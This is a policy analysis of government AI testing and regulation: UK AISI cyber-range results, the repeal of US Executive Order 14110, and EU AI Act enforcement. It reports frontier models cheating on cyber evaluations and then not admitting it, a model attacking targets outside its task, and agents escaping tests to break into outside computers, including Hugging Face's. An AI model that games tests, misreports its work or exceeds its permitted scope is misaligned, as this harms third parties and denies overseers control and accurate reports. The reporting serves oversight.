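AISI's most dramatic results came from cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The early ranges contained a planned chain of weaknesses and, as AISI acknowledges, lacked the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company. In 2025, models struggled beyond the first stages. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the model's score on expert-level puzzles as 73%.

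| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (32 steps) | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | At least one; second model to finish |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
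| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's view is that GPT-5.5 showed the gains were not confined to one company's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Mythos had scored 73% a few weeks earlier, so a three-point gap between models means little. Results on the ranges are noisier still. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports a rise from three successes to six in the newer version. That could be partly luck, because three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of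 progress because no earlier model had managed it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder cyber range with no planted route for the attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. The prediction was wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models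 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no staff watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks a better set-up, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, called the result a significant step up. It advised organisations to reassess their defences but did not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected network.

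Other tests in 2026 showed why a score alone is not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when testers asked. In the September simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Another program simulated every action and response, so the model harmed no real systems.

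AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools of a real attacker, and that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began watching runs in real time. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. A government that wants realistic tests of dangerous models needs to fund containment as well as measurement.

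### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network works on shared testing methods so that countries can compare results. It has no authority over its members or over companies.

Its first joint exercise, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a document it was given. The second, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages and found that their safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, looked at AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and at methods for testing their cyber skills. The first two exercises improved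 the science of testing but could not provide warning before release, because they used models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, were already available for download.

Britain and the United States have cooperated most closely on unreleased models, jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In December 2025 the wider network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that again omits "safety" but more closely describes what the members do together.

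### Expertise without power

These institutes are arguably the most successful part of the response so far. Britain's institute, AISI, was running while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and it has the staff to design its own tests and revise them as models improve. Companies have given it versions of their models that would be dangerous if released to the public. techUK's *Budget Bytes* calls AISI one of Britain's most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem, although techUK is a trade body for the technology industry and welcomes an agency that cannot regulate its members. AISI's findings have also reached officials who can act on them, including ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre.

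It is harder to show that the tests have changed what companies do. Safeguards against biological misuse became much more difficult to defeat while AISI was attacking them and reporting weaknesses to developers, and its work probably helped. But companies had their own reasons to improve, and the variation between them suggests their effort and spending mattered most.

Critics argue that voluntary access leaves testers dependent on the firms they examine. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between companies and outside evaluators, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. AP notes that the companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. Government institutes have more standing and do not need the companies' fees, but they also rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. In October 2026 OpenAI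 and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, more than the government's whole £165 million biosecurity programme. The lab is separate from AISI, but the arrangement gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests.

Companies plausibly share more with a technical partner than they would with a regulator that could use the results against them, and the British record gives some support to this argument for voluntary testing. The argument does not cover companies that refuse to cooperate, or that want to release a model despite a bad result. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain, which would add legal authority to AISI's existing expertise. The EU's AI Office can already demand information by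 law.

Even with such powers, testing before release does little about models with downloadable weights, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that the leading downloadable models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a test leads one company to restrict its model, defenders may therefore have only a few months to prepare.

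### Secrecy in the American system

The American centre is weaker than AISI in funding and leadership, and in 2026 it also became much less open. AP reports that it stopped publishing its assessments and that in August Congress began asking why. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an exception, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale, rather than the centre, announced the results.

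*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that both companies and campaigners were worried about secrecy, and pointed to an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. By the beginning of August, the White House had finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order. It had still not released the framework by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what standard a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

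Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed account of a successful biological or cyber test could help an attacker. AISI withholds such details but still publishes its methods, its main results and their weaknesses. Publishing the American framework and a list of participating companies would do little to help an attacker. While these remain unpublished, a company can cite a government review as reassurance even though outsiders don't know what the review involved.

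Political control makes the missing reports more worrying. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more of the money it needs.

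## The 2023 US executive order and its repeal

The American testing institute has always depended on companies' consent, but the Biden administration, which founded it, also made some reporting mandatory. On 30 October 2023, two days before the government announced the institute, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

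### A reporting duty under a Korean War law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute. Presidents mostly use it to prioritise defence contracts or subsidise scarce materials. The Act also lets them demand reports from companies, inspect their records and study what American industry can supply for national defence. The order's reporting duty rested on these information-gathering powers. Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand for information under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

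*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) placed the reporting duty on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. A company cannot know before training whether its model will have such abilities, so Biden set provisional compute thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because these models are much smaller than chatbots and would never reach the general threshold.

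Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software or tools to affect real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

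Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, a speed at which a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government also planned to use a separate emergency law to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The reporting duty began with a company's plans to train a model, so it also covered models that never went on sale. Bengio and colleagues had wanted rules to cover such models. But the duty only required companies to share information, so a company could report alarming test results and legally release the model the next day.

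### How many tasks agencies finished

Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 tasks in the order, including the reporting duty, and many had short deadlines. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start the reporting, the Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity, and the Energy Department had 270 days to plan and begin building tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

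The White House reported that agencies met every deadline. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* could not confirm much of this claim from public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked a smaller set of tasks in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Who checked | Tasks examined | Confirmed complete | The rest |
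|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, day 90 | 21 due | 11 (52%) | 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed |
| Stanford HAI, day 180 | 69 due | 49 (71%) | 11 in progress, 9 without conclusive evidence |
| GAO, June 2024 | 13 due by the end of March | 13 (100%) | None |

Some unconfirmed tasks may still have been finished, because some agencies published little and some work was secret. GAO could see agencies' internal evidence, which probably helps explain its better result. However, the 13 tasks it reviewed all concerned hiring, guidance and committees inside government, not the developers' reports. At least one task counted as complete was also late. The General Services Administration issued its framework for approving new cloud technologies on 27 June, about three months after the latest deadline in GAO's sample.

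Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) listed guidelines against the misuse of models among the milestones of July 2024, but the AI Safety Institute had released them only as a draft for public comment. On the order's first anniversary, the White House reported more than 100 completed actions, all on schedule. Stanford HAI last updated its tracker on 18 June 2024, so there is no outside count to check that claim against.

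The evidence suggests that agencies did most of the work the order assigned, and did it quickly for the federal government. But this evidence consists of counts of outputs, and the order's effect on developers depended on the Commerce Department.

### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan in a speech at Stanford the same day.

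A single survey soon goes out of date, so on 11 September the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it planned in the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. The draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, which would have stopped companies from halving their totals by counting it as one. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

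The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". The rule therefore targeted the next generation of models, before their release.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Georgetown's AGORA entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed the rule as unfinished in November, and no final version followed. Trump's revocation of the order then removed the instruction to write it. The January 2024 survey was therefore the only general collection of reports under the order. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed any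 official's decision.

### The case for repeal

Trump had promised to repeal the order during his campaign. His administration's later AI Action Plan (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) justified the repeal on the grounds that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The bureau's own figures do not show much of a burden from the reporting itself. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time.

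The word "foreshadowed" is easier to defend. Biden had told officials to take steps towards making NIST's voluntary risk guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Commerce draft would have let the bureau ask about matters the draft didn't list, and the bureau expected the rule to cover more companies as AI spread. A company could reasonably see the survey as a first step. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) also objected on technical grounds to the use of compute thresholds.

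The legal objection was that the president had used an emergency law to regulate an industry that Congress had left alone. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that the Defense Production Act exists to get physical goods made in a crisis. Truman and Eisenhower used it for military contracts and minerals, Ford for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump and Biden for vaccines during the pandemic. Mehra objected to broader uses by either party, including Trump's order to keep meat-packing plants open and Biden's use of the Act for baby formula. She argued that AI posed only a speculative threat and that some of the order's concerns, such as job losses, had no direct connection to national security.

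Commerce replied, in effect, that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would soon build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and safe from theft. It also wanted to know what hostile states or terrorists might do with them. Mehra conceded that Biden had "plausibly derived" the disclosure duty from the Act's wording on information. The reporting duty therefore had a stronger legal basis than her general criticism suggests, although courts might have objected to a permanent system of supervision based on the same wording. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it.

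Biden's order also drew political complaints because it dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and racial equity. Trump's replacement called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump could have addressed this complaint by dropping the rest of the order and keeping the reporting duty. In January 2025 Mehra still thought it unclear whether he would repeal all of the order or only part.

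### What replaced it

Trump repealed the whole order on 20 January 2025. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Going by the lettering, the order is the 59th entry on a list of Biden measures that he cancelled together.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, commits the government to a policy of "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and puts no duty on developers (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

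The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. LexBlog's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025) counts more than 90 proposed federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and notes that the plan has no legal force. Most of the plan focused on building data centres faster, selling American AI abroad and removing regulations.

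### What outlasted the repeal

In 2024, Axios thought a new administration would struggle to undo the order once agencies had completed most of its tasks. Brad Carson, a former Obama official who led the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) that it would make no sense to throw the work away and start again.

Some of Biden's AI policy survived the repeal. The testing institute continued under a new name, since Commerce could keep running it without Biden's order, and the Action Plan gave it a role in studying the national security risks of frontier models. GAO records that the budget office replaced Biden's memos with two new ones meant to speed up the use and purchase of AI. Agencies kept the chief AI officers that Biden had made them appoint. NIST's risk framework also remained, though Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action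 Plan* (2025) reported that NIST would delete its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The government can still demand documents from developers through federal contracts, but for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action* explains that companies selling language models to agencies may have to disclose their evaluations and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) to prove "ideological neutrality". Companies that do not sell to the government do not have to disclose anything.

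California and New York adopted the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order in their frontier AI laws, and California also kept the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The repeal did not weaken these laws because they do not depend on the order, although Trump opposed such state laws in a December 2025 order.

The reporting duty depended on companies submitting new answers every few months, so it ended as soon as the government stopped asking for them. Agencies had already published the guidance and hired the specialists, and a new president had little reason to get rid of either.

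### Fast, but easy to undo

Biden signed the order 334 days after ChatGPT's release, and the survey went out on day 422. METR's trend, in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, implies about 3.2 doublings by then, compared with 7.5 before the EU's duties for model developers applied. That was fast for a government that started with no law on the subject. If Anderljung and colleagues are right that the models of 2023 were not yet a severe threat to public safety, the survey arrived before the danger.

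Biden could act this quickly partly because he only asked companies for information and set no limits on what they could build, so he did not need votes in Congress. The permanent version, a quarterly reporting rule, took longer. Commerce proposed it 317 days after Biden signed the order and 651 days after ChatGPT's release, and it never took effect. A fair comparison of speed with Europe should account for the difference between one confidential US survey and Europe's lasting set of duties.

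The order's lack of durability is harder to dispute, though the repeal was not in itself a failure of government. Voters had elected a president who promised it, and a policy that no election can change would be a worse problem. A more serious criticism is that the Biden administration left its most important safeguard in the form that was easiest to undo. If Commerce had finished the rule in 2024, the next administration would ordinarily have had to propose removing it, take public comments and give reasons, which would have taken months. Undoing a law would have required a majority in both houses of Congress. Even without Trump, the duty depended on an Act that Congress must renew periodically and that, as Mehra notes, it allowed to lapse in 1990.

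Because of the repeal, no federal reporting duty was in force when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In June Trump asked developers for early access to their models, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls a notable departure from his deregulatory approach. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the new stance as "more cautious, custodial". The 2026 arrangement can give the government better information than Biden's in one respect, because its testers can examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's account of its own tests. But a company can decline to give access, whereas it could not legally decline the January 2024 survey.

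## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

No single leader can cancel the EU's counterpart to the reporting duty that President Trump cancelled in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that disobey. The bill that the Commission proposed in April 2021 contained none of these duties.

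### How models entered a law about uses

The 2021 bill classed AI by its use. A company selling software that screens job applicants would have had strict duties, while the maker of a spam filter would have had almost none. This worked badly for a model that could do both jobs. If a recruitment firm built its product on someone else's model, the firm would have had to meet the duties, but only the model's developer knew the training data and could change the model.

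Governments began to address the gap before ChatGPT appeared. In Uuk's account, Slovenia suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed handling such models separately from other AI systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position would have extended some of the duties for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later.

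The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing duties directly on developers of foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and publish "model cards", short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to catch up with OpenAI and lobbied against strict rules for models.

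The three governments had a point about cost, since most uses of a model are harmless and start-ups have much less money for compliance than Google. But a model can contribute to severe harm outside any regulated application. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using a hiring tool or a medical device, so rules on specific uses would not cover the conversation. The developer is usually the only company that can test for the danger and add safeguards to the model.

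Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. Parliament won binding duties on models, backed by fines, but most developers faced only light duties. The heavy ones applied only to developers whose models were above a high compute threshold. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was above the threshold and everything Mistral had released by then was below it. The Act also kept the idea of codes, leaving the detail to a code of practice that developers would help to draft. Parliament approved the law in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

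### Two tiers of duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Article 53 sets the duties for all such models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause society-wide harm.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
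|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
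| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 mostly requires developers to provide information. They keep the technical documentation themselves and hand it over when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, asks for it. National authorities can also obtain it through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content in a standard form. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes this form as a list of the main data collections with explanations. Authors and publishers can use the summary to find out whether a developer is likely to have trained on their work.

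The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities, its number of business users, or a warning from independent experts. This partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of capability, because the threshold only determines who has the burden of proof. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. But it needs evidence to designate a model, and it may not have any until the developer has put the model on the market.

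### From duties to steps in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out how they can do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI developers, and the much longer chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

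A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a safety framework that divides each risk into levels and states which level would be unacceptable. Before releasing a model, it must test for at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It compares the results with its own levels, adds safeguards where needed, and holds the model back if the risk is still unacceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining the decision. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

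After release, the developer must monitor the model and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers would probably fall under the five-day limit.

The AI Office does not approve releases, and developers choose their own limits, so a careless company could set lenient ones and stay within them. But it must give those limits to the Office in writing, and if it releases a model that exceeds them, its own written limits are evidence against it.

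Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission said signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

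Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company can reasonably object if officials use a voluntary text to add duties that legislators never passed. But Meta still had to comply with Article 55, and it had to convince the AI Office of its compliance some other way, without an agreed checklist.

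### Enforcement, step by step

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them during the first year. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that month that the Commission would rely in the meantime on warnings from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel for the first ten months. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a series of increasingly severe powers.

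| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None needed | Question and advise developers informally | Since August 2025 |
| Request for information (RFI) | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test a model itself or through appointed experts | None announced |
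| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission calls the informal dialogues its "first tool of choice" on its help desk for the Act, and says it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. The first formal step is a request for information (RFI). An RFI must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings.

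Accounts differ on what happens if a company ignores a request for information (RFI). Mondaq's article puts the fine at up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an extra stage, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first RFIs were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account of a milder first request and a stricter second one.

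If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the technical means by which a developer must give access and how independent experts are chosen. The regulation also covers proceedings that could end in a fine, in which a company can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

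The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), describes the fine as the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. An order to withdraw a model might cost a company more than the fine if it earns much of its money in Europe.

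Businesses that build on an AI model can also complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules, for example by withholding documentation. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler, whose firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of model developers. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman saying the same that day. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post in which Henna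 Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, discussed the requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates her post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026).

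The other set went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq's article both put their number at more than 30. Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had been asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data. Borak also gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects, in the United States, Europe and Asia, so about 20 is probably the correct number for this set. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

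The copyright requests show that, without penalties, some companies complied poorly with even a simple duty. Filling in a standard summary form is much easier than assessing the risk of a biological attack, yet a year after the duty began to apply, about 20 or more companies had either not published a summary or not answered the AI Office's questions. Some may have been relying on the grace period, which runs until August 2027 for models already on sale before August 2025.

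### Questions about agents that escaped their tests

The safety requests came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews article cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

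On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises from a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

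Virkkunen's explanation exposed a weakness in incident reporting. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A five-day reporting deadline is of little use if the developer does not notice the break-in.

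The Commission may also have trouble proving that the Act applied. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that a laboratory test falls outside the law even when it goes wrong. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, called this a legislative gap, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. They also regretted that the EU had shelved a plan to make it easier to sue AI companies for harm.

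The Commission rejects this reading. One of its officials, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, conceded that it would not apply the rules during testing, but said that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, since an agent attacking outside computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. It also means that the Commission would usually act after an escape, while the developer would remain responsible for the safety of the test beforehand. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission may also have to show that the attack affected the EU.

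On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would directly test the disputed exclusion. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

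### Staff and scientists

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

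The two teams supervise about ten developers of the most advanced models, with roughly seven people for each developer. That may be enough to read documents and ask informed questions, but the same people also deal with copyright, smaller developers and guidance for industry. Britain's AISI has more technical staff than both teams combined, although it has no law to enforce. Benifei told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the AI Office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks.

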